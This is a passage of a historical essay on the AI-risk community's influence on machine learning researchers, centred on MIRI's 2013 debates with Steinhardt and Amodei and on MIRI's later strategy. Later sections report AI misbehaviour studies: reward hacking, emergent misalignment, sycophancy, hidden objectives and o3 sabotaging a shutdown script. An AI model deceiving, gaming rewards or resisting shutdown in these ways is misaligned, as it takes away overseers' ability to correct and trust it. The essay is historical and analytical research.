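| Taylor | By 2016, on MIRI's staff | None | 2016, MIRI's machine learning project | By 2016 | Left MIRI |
| Olah | By June 2016, paper with Amodei | None | Before 2016 | June 2016 paper | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Krueger | By June 2020, report with Critch | Machine learning, Montreal | Before 2020 | By June 2020 | University posts |

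A date that begins with "by" is the latest that first contact could have happened, since someone may read a forum for years before leaving any record there. Better records could only move first contacts earlier, which would turn some of the open cases into prior members.

Steinhardt and Christiano were members in the narrow sense before they worked in machine learning. Krakovna was a member in the broad sense before she worked on neural networks, and Amodei very probably was too. None of the four was an established machine learning researcher whom the community then convinced. This counts against the claim that they show the field coming to accept the community's view. Steinhardt's record in particular is close to that of the hypothetical student who finds LessWrong at nineteen.

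The four are also a selected group, remembered because they became prominent in AI safety. Nobody has counted the LessWrong readers who went into machine learning and never worked on safety, or the machine learning students who read the same essays and were unmoved, so we cannot infer from these four careers how often reading the forum led to safety work.

### Is sending members into a field a way of engaging with it?

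Defenders can accept the dates and still reply that retraining is a normal way to engage with a field. Francis Crick came to biology from physics, and nobody concludes that the physicists who made that move were ignoring biology. A small group without expertise has few better options than having some of its members acquire it. Two people who were arguing about hostile AI on LessWrong in 2010 took up learning theory and machine learning at Berkeley and Stanford within a few years, and these were demanding choices.

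The word "sending" is the weak point in this reply. Steinhardt listed AI risk among his reasons, along with robots, cognitive science and a wish to be useful. MIRI was recruiting mathematicians in those years and was not trying to place people in university AI departments. In the transcript of the October meeting, Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky distinguishes people who will influence others from "a community of people who do research work", and says that MIRI was trying to gather the latter. LessWrong gave its readers a reason to care about AI, but they decided for themselves to study machine learning.

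SPARC is the best evidence of more deliberate recruitment, because it exposed gifted teenagers to the subject before they had chosen a career. But it was tiny, and two of its five founders were people whose careers are in question here. Larger efforts came at the end of the period or after it. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* records a grant of $111,757, recommended for a workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students", and a three-week summer fellowship that the Center ran for MIRI in July 2015. The fellowship had some success in finding staff for MIRI, so it drew talent towards the institute and away from machine learning departments.

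Critics add that the members who did retrain came to disagree with MIRI on central points. By October 2013 Steinhardt doubted that logical approaches would scale up to human-level AI, and he and Amodei rejected some of Yudkowsky's basic examples of how an AI could go wrong. Christiano, who had worked more closely with Yudkowsky than any of the others, also moved from logic to systems that researchers could build and test. If learning the field made members doubt MIRI's programme, their careers are hard to cite as evidence of the institute's good judgement. They count more in favour of the broad community, which funded and published such people without requiring them to agree.

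The disagreement strengthens one part of the defenders' case, though, because it shows that members were bringing knowledge of machine learning back to the forum, at least on statistics. Steinhardt told LessWrong that one of its favourite ideas about statistics was wrong and explained why with theorems, and hundreds of readers could follow the argument. MIRI's research, meanwhile, stayed with logic.

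### Two papers, 2016 and 2017

In June 2016 three of the four appeared together on a paper that gave machine learning researchers a list of safety problems in their own vocabulary. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, dealt with accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that follows from poor design. Their running example was a cleaning robot:

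- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess covers its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** Nobody can check every item the robot throws away, so it has to learn from occasional feedback that sweet wrappers are rubbish and mobile phones are not.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out different ways of mopping, but never on an electrical socket.
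- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Each of these can happen to a system of modest intelligence, and a doctoral student could start an experiment on any of them. This mattered for the paper's reception. Conn, who interviewed Amodei for FLI that August, had watched the White House's AI symposia that summer and noticed how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues (Conn 2016, *Transcript*).

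Olah announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". This put some distance between the paper and the AI risk community. But one of the paper's authors had posted on LessWrong in 2010 about containing a hostile AI, and another had commented on the post.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, three of whom had documented ties to the AI risk community from 2013 or earlier: Christiano, Steinhardt and, if MIRI's description is right, Amodei. A fourth, John Schulman of OpenAI, taught a class on optimisation at SPARC in 2016 or 2017, according to Kumar, which is too late to show that he belonged to the community before the paper. Olah and Dan Mané, both of Google Brain, have no earlier tie on record. If anyone on the paper was a recruit from machine learning, it was one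 of these last three, who have received much less attention in the dispute. Any recruits were probably brought in by colleagues who had gone from the community into machine learning, though no author has left a dated account of that.

The second paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), turned a safety idea into a working method. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists its authors as Christiano, Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Amodei, in a collaboration between DeepMind and OpenAI. They wanted to train a system on a task for which nobody can write down the reward. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, gives every moment of a clip a score and adds the scores up. The model takes the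 chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B to be

exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person picks A is about 0.73, or about 0.71 after allowing for a 10% chance that the person answers at random. If the person picks B, the program adjusts the network to give that choice a higher probability. Meanwhile, a second program learns by trial and error to earn as much of the predicted reward as it can, and the next clips come from its new behaviour.

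They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. The formula is the rule for noisy choice from the coffee example. Companies later used versions of the method to train chatbots.

Christiano had been a member of the AI risk community before he worked in machine learning, and Amodei was probably one too. Leike had already worked with MIRI staff. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had spoken at the institute's Singularity Summit in 2010, but he was already an AI researcher with a doctorate on machine intelligence, so he belongs with the established scientists. Brown and Martic have no recorded tie to the community. By 2017 Christiano and Amodei were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which disclosed this when it made a large grant to their employer, OpenAI.

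## What did these researchers tell MIRI, and did it change course?

On 27 October 2013, nearly three years before they co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Steinhardt and Amodei met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in person, along with Karnofsky, and tried to change MIRI's views on what it should study and whom it should talk to. Steinhardt discussed the subject again with Muehlhauser the following January. MIRI published edited records of both conversations, so we can compare the advice with what the institute did afterwards.

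### The meeting of October 2013

Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad without quite knowing what it was. In the transcript that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky explained the mission by saying that civilisation was not dealing with the danger, so MIRI should "just go do it". He said he had never had much hope of handing finished results to a careless project thirty years later. He thought whoever built a safe machine would have to care about safety from the start, but would not have to work at MIRI.

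Muehlhauser added that the fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and that a system designed for safety would look very different. So MIRI's director passed over machine learning even though he thought it might well reach human-level AI first, with a dangerous result.

MIRI's summary of the meeting lists twelve disagreements. Steinhardt drafted it, and Yudkowsky rewrote the descriptions of his own position that he thought Steinhardt had put badly.

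### Whether safety has to come first

Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people have done on safety, the later they can add it to a system during development. Those who have done little must build it in from the beginning, and must then persuade everyone else to do the same. Amodei imagined Google building, within 10 or 20 years, a vision system as good as the human visual cortex, using statistical methods whose workings nobody could follow. He asked whether it would be unsafe to put that system inside a Friendly AI.

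Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to use it, as long as it learned within a well-understood algorithm and only reported what it saw. He worried more about the parts that choose actions, and most of all about parts that rewrite the machine's code, because an error there could distort the purpose of every later version. Designers might reuse pieces of a large patchwork system in a safe one, but they probably could not make an existing patchwork system safe by adding a safe design to it.

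He was therefore less hostile to machine learning than his critics often suppose. His objection was to relying on it for the machine's goals.

### Statistical guarantees

Steinhardt remarked that statistics came up in all his arguments with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky gave the example of drawing 1,001 balls at random from a barrel that may contain some bad ones. If exactly one of the balls drawn is bad, it is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that it comes last, after 1,000 good ones, is 1 in 1,001. A perfect record followed immediately by a failure is therefore rare, whatever the barrel contains. Yudkowsky trusted that reasoning completely, but only while the draws came from the same barrel. A machine that became superintelligent would have options it had never had in testing, which amounts to drawing from a new barrel.

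Steinhardt answered that the world changes all the time, so a system that broke whenever its circumstances changed would fail long before it became powerful. He also thought statistical methods could do without strong assumptions. For example, the gambler's bound that he explained on LessWrong four months later holds even if somebody rigs the races. But it would not have reassured Yudkowsky, who feared a single failure from which nobody would recover. The bound guarantees only that the gambler's average loss will be close to that of the best person he copies, and one disastrous race out of 10,000 barely affects an average.

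His alternative was more modest than "proving the AI safe" suggests. He called logic a poor fit for the outside world, and expected a machine to reason about that world with probabilities. He wanted proof for the core that governs self-modification, so that each rewrite would not add another chance of error. If a machine rewrites itself 1,000 times, with an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake each time, it has only about a 37% chance of avoiding one.

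### The smiling faces

Yudkowsky then described an AI that has made people happy 10,000 times, always by making them smile. Once it is powerful enough to manufacture smiles directly, it covers everything with tiny smiling faces. Its behaviour changes because it has new options, and nothing in its record showed that this would happen.

Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei said that its model of the world was very brittle. They argued that a machine able to make people smile in all sorts of situations must understand a lot about people, so it should not confuse happiness with a picture of a face. Yudkowsky replied that the machine was not confused, and that its programmers had misunderstood which of the two it was pursuing.

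Amodei suggested that most potentially catastrophic AIs would make some cruder mistake and break down before they could do harm. Yudkowsky agreed that a machine must work to be safe, but saw no reason why a working machine must be safe. He used the phrase "reality bites back" to explain the difference between beliefs and values. A machine that believes things fall upwards soon makes a wrong prediction and can correct itself, but if a tenth of its values are wrong, nothing it observes will reveal the error.

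This was the strongest argument either side made that day, because it explains why a capable machine might have accurate beliefs but terrible goals. It does not show that such a machine would give no sign of its goals beforehand, which Steinhardt and Amodei doubted.

### Learning goals from people

Steinhardt agreed that giving a machine the right procedure for finding out its goals was a real problem, but he expected ordinary research to work on it, because people would want AI to do things too complicated to specify by hand. He described programs that watch an expert drive and infer the driver's goals. They start with a list of features, such as smooth, bumpy and slippery road, and work out how much the driver cares about each.

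This is inverse reinforcement learning, although Steinhardt did not use the name. Yudkowsky replied, "I have not heard of that as a reinforcement learning paradigm." He may have met the idea under another description. Still, Ng and Russell had published their paper on it thirteen years earlier, and Russell would soon propose the technique as a route to safe AI. MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded, was two and a half blocks from Russell's campus. This exchange supports the charge of neglect more directly than any other in the transcript.

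Yudkowsky's objection, that someone had already sorted the roads into smooth and slippery, was still a good one. He would have been impressed by a program that knew nothing about video games, watched a stranger play Super Mario Bros., and concluded that the player wanted to survive. Steinhardt thought that forming the concept of survival was a problem of learning about the world, which any advanced AI would have to solve anyway.

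That led to the question of whether human values are "natural categories", meaning concepts that a machine would form simply in order to make good predictions. Yudkowsky's test case was Terri Schiavo, an American woman in a persistent vegetative state whose family fought in court over ending her life support. He argued that whether she still counted as a person depends on what people value, so a machine could predict everything about her without settling that question. Steinhardt thought that a machine would need such concepts to predict what people do. He estimated that a person's "actual desires" would be one of perhaps a thousand concepts in the machine's model of that person, and conceded that nothing would connect that concept to the machine's actions. By this point they agreed that the machine would know a great deal about people, and the open problem was how to make it act on the right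 part of that knowledge.

### Looking inside the machine

Karnofsky had suggested in 2012 that AI might work like Google Maps, which proposes a route and leaves the driving to the user. At the meeting, Amodei and Steinhardt defended a similar idea, a system that answers questions without pursuing goals. They thought its internal state should not be too hard to examine. Yudkowsky thought a system without goals might be possible but would take 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI.

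Yudkowsky also imagined asking a machine to cure malaria. It designs a protein factory that includes a small second AI, labeled the "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The machine isn't hiding anything, and the label is accurate from its point of view, but nobody reading the plan would notice the danger. Amodei proposed asking the machine to predict what would happen with and without the second AI. Yudkowsky agreed that people could catch the problem this way, unless someone had tried to make the machine safer by forbidding it to look more than a year ahead.

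Yudkowsky then volunteered that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this "the linchpin point". Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagreed about the historical record. Yudkowsky said that researchers first find a method that works, then try to understand it, and use it anyway if they cannot. Steinhardt thought that getting a method to work and understanding it went together, since people have to understand a program somewhat to debug it.

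During this exchange, a year after the ImageNet result, Yudkowsky said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that they were the hottest thing around. Yudkowsky then tried to distinguish the newer "deep belief networks" from the older kind, and Steinhardt said they were the same thing with new branding.

### Who should do the work

Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky "and his like self-crafted team" and needed a large, decentralised field of brilliant academics, comparable to string theory. He told MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt, the people Steinhardt knew and others who actually worked on AI, and less with whichever academics happened to pay attention.

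Yudkowsky doubted that academics would make progress, because he kept meeting people who invented a scheme for safe AI and never asked how it could go wrong, which a computer security expert would do automatically. Karnofsky replied that criticising one's own ideas was standard practice in any developed field, and that people skipped it here because they did not take the subject seriously. Amodei pointed out that Yudkowsky's reasoning was circular, since his evidence that he had a rare skill came entirely from Friendly AI, a subject whose importance was in dispute and which too few people worked on seriously to allow a comparison. Steinhardt added that nobody should judge newcomers by the proposals they make in their first hundred hours.

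Muehlhauser was puzzled by the argument. He said engaging academia was a large part of his job, and Yudkowsky had just lectured at MIT. The disagreement was about which academics to approach and what to tell them, and MIRI was trying to interest mathematicians. Muehlhauser thought a more substantive disagreement was whether the work should be public, because knowledge of how to build a safe AI could help someone else build an unsafe one.

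Steinhardt and Amodei also disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to present problems. They thought a clear description in English would be enough, since academics are trained to formalise things. Yudkowsky believed MIRI had to make a problem so precise that it was half solved before outsiders would work on it. That was why MIRI promoted the Löbian obstacle, the puzzle about machines trusting their successors. He said he did not think it was a big obstacle to building AI, and it might never arise in practice, but it was precise enough for other people to start on. Steinhardt admitted that he had heard this several times and misunderstood it every time.

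According to this explanation, MIRI did not believe that the future of humanity depended on Löb's theorem. But it also means that MIRI picked its best-known problem partly because it appealed to mathematicians, and Karnofsky was questioning that choice of audience.

Neither side persuaded the other. Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again on 16 January 2014. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records him telling them that they did "not see eye to eye on AI", which he traced to the October discussion. He added that putting some money into the area was a possibility.

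### Steinhardt's advice in January 2014

Five days later Steinhardt talked to Muehlhauser alone. MIRI's (2014) summary of the conversation is the clearest record of what a young machine learning researcher thought the institute should do.

Steinhardt advised MIRI to begin with bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems. He argued that autonomous systems were spreading and people relied on them more, so society needed ways to prevent unacceptable software errors. People could care about that without accepting MIRI's views about self-improving superintelligence. He did not accept all of those views himself, but still thought the problem was really important. He disagreed with some of the first claims he saw on MIRI's website.

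Muehlhauser had already drafted an article along these lines, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs". He said some people had been unenthusiastic because they thought it would lead researchers to work on things of little value. He had evidence for their view from MIRI's workshops, where people who treated the problems as interesting mathematics could work all day on something very close to what the institute needed and produce nothing useful to it. The best contributions came from people who kept asking how an AI would use the result.

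Steinhardt said he could not persuade AI researchers that decision theory mattered to safety, because he did not think it was likely to. Decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, was one of MIRI's main subjects. Muehlhauser conceded that program synthesis, in which software writes other software to meet a specification, might be more useful. Steinhardt recommended three other topics:

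- **Specifications.** Researchers were already fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement. They were much worse at writing a requirement that matches what people intuitively want.
- **Flexible verification.** Proofs could combine logic with probability, so that a system could meet some requirements with high probability instead of certainty.
- **Interpretability.** Anything that makes predictions should have "hooks" that let people see how it works. Researchers did some of this already with autoencoders, networks that learn to compress their input and reconstruct it, but perhaps not enough.

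He also recommended working through a series of increasingly hard problems, from current systems to those of a few decades later, instead of reasoning abstractly about the final problem. Muehlhauser objected that designers can test a self-driving car, turn it off and adjust it, but may get no second attempt with a machine that improves itself.

### MIRI's choices in 2014 and 2015

In 2014, MIRI's research did not move in the direction advised. That year MIRI published its first formal research agenda, under the heading "Agent Foundations". Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares drafted it while they were the institute's only full-time researchers. Its main topics included decision theory, "logical uncertainty" (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove) and "Vingean reflection" (how a machine can reason about a successor smarter than itself).

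The agenda did include the problems of specifying values and making a system tolerate its designers' errors. At the October meeting, Steinhardt had said he was much more excited about how a machine with unlimited computing power could acquire an unknown utility function than about the Löbian obstacle. The agenda contained a version of the utility function problem, but Yudkowsky had already thought about value learning for years, so it is unclear whether Steinhardt's enthusiasm made a difference.

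Late in 2014 a critic on LessWrong complained that MIRI's reading guide for prospective researchers had dropped sixty years of work by people who had actually built AI programs. Soares replied that knowledge of modern AI was useful background but not a prerequisite for MIRI's current work, though practical knowledge would become crucial later. He compared that work to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of a program that would play perfect chess on an impossibly large computer. Shannon did not need the chess programming tricks of his day to say what perfect play meant, and Soares argued that MIRI likewise first had to say what "friendly" meant. Another reader answered that a researcher who ignores practice may spend years formalising the wrong thing.

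Soares became executive director in June 2015 and took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum the following week. He expected his biggest change to be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". He planned to count conference papers, publications in prestigious venues and joint papers with outsiders, and he cited Karnofsky's 2012 critique as a list of the old institute's mistakes. This moved MIRI towards Karnofsky's advice about people but did not change its research. When asked how MIRI would make its work relevant to future developers, Soares said that Kolmogorov, who put probability theory on a formal basis, could not have answered that question until he had defined probability.

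Soares also made the most candid case for theory, saying he would rather have ten years until advanced AI, with systems built on well-understood foundations, than twenty years ending with systems made from "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". This preference makes sense if the people who build advanced AI use those foundations. Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei had doubted that they would.

One of Yudkowsky's problems from the October meeting did reach the field. He had asked for an agent that pursues a goal but sees no advantage in stopping people from pressing its off switch. Steinhardt first proposed a program that halts whenever it reads a 1, and thought computer scientists who verify software had probably solved most versions of the problem. Yudkowsky objected that a clever agent would put its hand in front of the button. By the end Steinhardt agreed that Yudkowsky's version was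 hard, but thought it depended on other problems researchers should solve first. In 2015 Soares and others published a workshop paper on the problem, "Corrigibility", and in October 2016 MIRI (2016) reported that FHI and DeepMind had worked on the problem together.

### The machine learning agenda of 2016

In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced what looked like the change its critics had asked for. Half the research team (Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of their time for at least a year on making advanced machine learning systems safe. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out eight research areas, including "mild optimisation", which limits how hard a system pursues its goal, and "impact measures", which limit how much it changes the world.

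MIRI had not come to favor deep learning. Taylor and colleagues planned for what MIRI considered a relatively pessimistic case, in which little time was left and AI was built on methods no more principled than the deep learning of the day. In October Soares said he did not see the new agenda as a shift in strategy. He described it as a natural result of hiring people with their own views, and said the strategy was still to do research that others would not do.

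Little came of the project. Taylor, who led it, explained why in a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS abbreviates the title of the 2016 paper). She had chosen problems that seemed important and plausibly soluble, without a strong sense of how to solve them, and they turned out to be very difficult. In retrospect, one line of work, on detecting when a system's training examples leave a question open, looked like a dead end. The problems also did not suit the pure theory she preferred, because it was often unclear what a mathematical solution would look like. She had mostly worked on other things, including logical uncertainty, and admitted that this made the official story "somewhat misleading".

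Soares's own scores show the same pattern. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), he rated the year's best result in each area from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress) and listed his predicted ratings alongside. Most of the machine learning agenda falls under the last two rows.

| Area | 2015 predicted | 2015 result | 2016 predicted | 2016 result | 2017 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
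| Logical uncertainty and related work | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI's results were best where its researchers were strongest. That is a reasonable defence of its specialising in logic, but it also shows what the institute lost by having so few people who knew machine learning.

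MIRI briefly tried to change course on its research, with half its staff, more than two years after the advice. Taylor attributed the attempt to her own thinking in March 2016, other researchers' expectation that AI would arrive sooner, and talks with Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano. She did not mention the 2013 meeting.

### The advisers review MIRI's work

In 2016 Steinhardt and Amodei assessed MIRI again, this time to inform a funding decision by Open Philanthropy. They and two other advisers, Christiano and Olah, reviewed papers that MIRI had chosen as its best recent work, all from the 2014 agenda. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which one reviewer considered technically impressive.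 The advisers thought the output as a whole was what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

Not all four advisers were new to the question, and MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had much longer discussions with its staff. The outside reviewers are better evidence because they were new to the question. In MIRI's favor, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered its new result on logical uncertainty important.

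The advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy declined to give MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. It credited MIRI with describing the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when few others gave it much attention. But it believed MIRI's way of communicating had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem or afraid of being associated with it. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most favourable of the four.

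In 2017 the funder renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. That came to $1.25 million a year, close to the annual amount it had refused to give in 2016.

### From closed research to policy

MIRI did change how it dealt with the field. After Amodei and his co-authors published "Concrete Problems", the institute cut back on broad outreach to AI researchers and put that time into its contacts at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. MIRI gave the paper as the reason, so this is the best-documented case of the young researchers changing what it did. In February 2017 MIRI (2017) named Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, as a research adviser, and it was recruiting summer interns with Russell's centre at Berkeley.

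In 2017 MIRI began a new research programme and kept the results private, partly to avoid helping anyone build advanced AI sooner, a concern Muehlhauser had raised in 2013. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) made secrecy the default, the opposite of the open academic field that Karnofsky wanted. The programme sought new foundations for optimisation and kinds of reasoning that would be transparent by design. It therefore pursued transparency, Amodei's linchpin, by looking for an alternative to existing systems instead of studying them. In December 2020 MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the effort had "largely failed".

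In 2023, after ChatGPT made governments and the public more willing to discuss extinction from AI, MIRI moved most of its effort to policy and public communication. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and research continued as a lower priority. In 2015 Soares had seen only two paths to a good outcome, building a safe AI first or coordinating the whole world, and thought the first slightly more promising. MIRI now chose the second. The new strategy depends on rallying people behind safety, which Yudkowsky had argued in 2013, against Karnofsky and Amodei, was hard to do.

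Discussing its own past, MIRI said that a failed belief or strategy should simply be dropped, but its staff do not count the theoretical work as a failure. One employee, speaking personally during MIRI's fundraiser (2025), called it "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

### Which positions have held up

Steinhardt was right about neural networks. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are deep networks trained on data, the case in which Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's agenda least useful. Steinhardt and Amodei were also largely right about question answering. Language models could answer questions in plain English within about ten years of the meeting, without the extra half-century that Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky was right, however, that people would want systems that pursue goals, and companies soon turned their models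 into agents.

Steinhardt's claim that an AI would form human concepts in order to predict people has also held up well. Language models acquire detailed knowledge of what people value by learning to predict text. He and Yudkowsky agreed that this knowledge need not govern the machine's actions, and that has held up too. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which it gave users code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes said, in response to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave malign answers about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

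Nature published a version of this result in January 2026, and both sides of the 2013 argument can cite it as support. Narrow training changed the model's behaviour outside the situations it was trained on, which is close to Yudkowsky's worry about context. But the behaviour changed in a recognisably human way, as if the model had a general idea of bad conduct and had moved towards it. That supports Steinhardt's view that such concepts are natural for a machine to form.

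The smiling faces now look less far-fetched, at least on a small scale. By 2016 Steinhardt and Amodei were warning about a similar failure, a cleaning robot that covers its own camera. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had learned to please people instead of helping them. Users noticed within days and the company reversed the change, so this was the kind of early, visible failure that Amodei expected. Nobody has seen the sudden and irreversible version that Yudkowsky described.

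Yudkowsky's account of how the field works has been accurate so far on transparency. Companies deployed large networks and studied their insides afterwards. Amodei, by then running Anthropic, acknowledged in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers do not understand how their own systems work. He called for a race to find out before the systems became too powerful.

Researchers have made more progress than Yudkowsky's pessimism implied. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how one of Anthropic's models adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. Asked how it did the sum, the model described carrying the one. This supports Yudkowsky's warning about relying on a machine's account of itself, but it also shows researchers getting past that account. Their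 method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders, a descendant of the tool that Steinhardt mentioned in 2014. The teams knew there was something to look for, which real developers may not.

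The off-switch problem has moved from theory into experiments. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models arithmetic problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Companies train such models to finish tasks, so this may be a learned habit of removing obstacles rather than a considered wish to survive. Yudkowsky's 2013 example did not require such a wish either. His machine resists shutdown because it could not then finish stacking red blocks.

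Steinhardt also didn't expect AI below human level to have a huge effect on how people develop later AI. That now looks wrong, since companies use their models to write much of the code for the next ones. Yudkowsky's forecast about what researchers would work on failed much sooner. When Steinhardt said he knew of nobody working on how to give a machine the right procedure for learning its goals, Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years. Russell proposed a research programme on the problem the following year, and by 2017 Christiano, Leike and Amodei had trained a simulated robot on human preferences.

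## How many other established AI researchers shared the concern, and had the community persuaded them?

Steinhardt and Amodei were at the start of their careers when they argued with MIRI in 2013. The best-known attempt to name senior researchers who were also worried is Scott Alexander's May 2015 Slate Star Codex post, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He named ten living people, including Russell, along with Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

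Alexander was responding to journalists. Popular Science had reported that real AI researchers did not fear superintelligence, and Fusion had profiled Ng as a sceptic who built AI for a living. Alexander complained that such articles kept quoting the same few people, mainly Ng and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory.

To qualify for his list, a person had to be a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers, or a well-respected scientist at a large company. They also had to work in AI and machine learning and have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". The singularity is the point when machines start improving themselves faster than people can follow. The "and/or" meant that researchers who expected superhuman machines and looked forward to them could qualify too.

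| Researcher | Early dated evidence | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | 1995 textbook; convinced by 2013 | Grave danger unless AI changes its goal |
| Hans Moravec | Late 1990s, book | Robots as humanity's heirs, which he welcomed |
| Andrew Davison | 2006, by his own account | Enormous change, about which he was not very optimistic |
| Steve Omohundro | 2008, paper | Harmful drives unless designers choose goals well |
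| Shane Legg | 2008, doctoral thesis | Disaster or great prosperity, depending on preparation |
| David McAllester | 2008–09, scientific society's panel | An "incredibly dangerous scenario" |
| Marcus Hutter | 2012, paper | Competing machine minds, and less value placed on each life |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | 2012, book chapter | Competing machines with different goals |
| Murray Shanahan | 2011, interest; 2015, book | Both a threat to humanity's existence and an opportunity |
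| Richard Sutton | January 2015, talk | Machines outside human control, and people less important |

### Who on the list was worried

Of the ten, only Russell is known to have described changing his mind anywhere near 2013 to 2015, and he was already convinced by 2013. Seven of the others had publicly expressed concern by 2012. Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, was advising CSER by January 2015, but he had been interested in the subject for at least four years. Sutton's first dated statement was at a conference that FLI held in January 2015, but nothing suggests that he had thought differently before. So the list is poor evidence that the community was persuading senior researchers in those years.

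Not everyone on the list thought the outcome would be harmful. Moravec, a robotics pioneer formerly at Carnegie Mellon, expected machines to match people by 2040 and surpass them by 2050. He welcomed this and called intelligent robots our evolutionary heirs. Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, told the FLI conference that future AIs "will not be under our control" and that trying to enslave them would make them adversaries. He wanted laws and institutions to help the change go well, but thought it inevitable that conventional humans would matter less. In a 2023 talk titled "AI Succession", he argued that people should prepare for this handover without fearing it. Sutton agrees with Yudkowsky that superhuman machines would escape human control, but disagrees that this would be a catastrophe.

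Hutter, a theorist at the Australian National University, is harder to classify because he was making a forecast more than calling for anything to be prevented. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* he described a society of software agents competing for computing power, and predicted that the value of an individual life would fall, "with drastic consequences".

Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Switzerland built some of the best neural networks of the time, said on Reddit that Russell's concerns seemed reasonable. His own answer was the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement according to its initial utility function. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) names this design and Good's "intelligence explosion" as the two early theories of machines that improve themselves. Schmidhuber thought a Gödel machine's designer had one chance,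 at the beginning, to set it on the right path. But he also thought that other people would build machines with other utility functions, that the machines would compete, and that the goals best suited to the physical universe would spread, so a safe design would not be enough even if MIRI found one.

McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, wrote about "friendly AI" on his blog, so he had taken at least the phrase from Yudkowsky, but his reasoning was different. He thought the first general AIs would be safe because they would not be very intelligent, and that researchers could use them to test ideas such as his "servant mission", in which a machine's goal is to carry out one person's requests within the law.

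Alexander's evidence is uneven. For Moravec and Shanahan he quoted the Amazon descriptions of their books, and Shanahan's book had not come out yet. Part of his evidence on Sutton comes from a book by the American broadcaster Glenn Beck. Most of the other quotations come from the researchers' own papers, websites and talks.

### Two small circles

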